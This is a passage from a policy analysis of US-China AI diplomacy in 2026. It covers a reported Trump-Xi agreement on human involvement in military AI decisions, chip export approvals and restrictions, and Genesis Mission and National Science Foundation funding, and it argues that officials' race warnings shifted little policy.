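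Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the military agreement. Biden and Xi's narrower agreement of November 2024, on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, did appear in an official summary.

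The new agreement is compatible with racing, because it would let both countries develop military AI as fast as they liked, provided that a person approved major operations. Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. If a person approves a machine's plan in ten seconds, that approval may involve little real decision-making.

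Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China on 20 November and said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". He apparently sees the two as compatible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more room to approve talks, though Chan considers an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If Chan is right, a convincing warning that China had pulled ahead could end this diplomacy.

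The follow-up talks that the leaders had promised for November had not yet taken place after Shenzhen. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two governments had set them for the 27th. Bessent expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in charge. Abiri, writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, wanted the talks to move on to what developers must do before releasing a system. That would come much closer to affecting the pace of AI than anything the two countries have agreed so far.

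On this record, the warnings did not prevent cooperation, but there was little conflict between the two because none of these agreements required either country to slow down.

### Chips for China

AI chip sales are a harder test of whether officials act on their own warnings. A government convinced that a Chinese lead would be fatal should be reluctant to sell China the hardware it needs to catch up. Yet according to Lawder, by the time of the Beijing summit in May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip.

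A respectable argument for such sales is that they keep China dependent on American technology. Bessent seemed to be thinking of this in November when he noted that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, an effort he thought was probably many years behind. Still, anyone who took escape velocity seriously would want to be very sure of that argument before approving the sales. The administration approved them while its officials were warning that America had to stay ahead.

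On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Warnings about China presumably helped, but the timing suggests that a scandal at Nvidia had more to do with the new rules. Officials had been giving the warnings all year, and the rules came amid the scandal, which had set members of the administration arguing about chip controls.

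### Money for the Genesis Mission

Warnings of surprise should also affect what a government spends on science. In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million to teams applying AI to the Genesis Mission's challenges. The first awards were to be $500,000 to $750,000 each, and larger ones $6 million to $15 million over three years. The president's order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or very roughly $30 billion today, about 100 times what the department offered.

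CSIS observed at the start of the mission that the order provided no new funding and relied on redeploying the department's existing resources. Some research programmes would therefore lose money to the mission, and some scientists would lose computing time.

Meanwhile the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in 2027. The cut would be more than sixteen times the Genesis offer. Liu quotes Asad Ramzanali, an official in Biden's science office, who welcomed the Genesis money but worried about the cut. The foundation has paid for decades of research that led to modern AI, and he expects future advances to come partly from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists.

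Some of the evidence of damage is weak. Liu cites a university department that has limited its intake of research students for lack of money, but the limit began in 2024, before Trump returned to office. The cut was also only a request, and Congress had refused a similar one for 2026. Liu reports that Gil praised Congress's "fantastic support" for Genesis while asking for more, especially for AI supercomputers.

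The request still shows that the administration was willing to halve the budget for basic research. An official who feared that a rival's science might soon be impossible to catch up with would not normally propose this, unless he thought that AI could do without such research. The warnings gave the Genesis Mission its purpose and much of its publicity, and they helped Gil argue for more computing. But by April 2026 they had shifted far less money than the comparison with the Manhattan Project implied.
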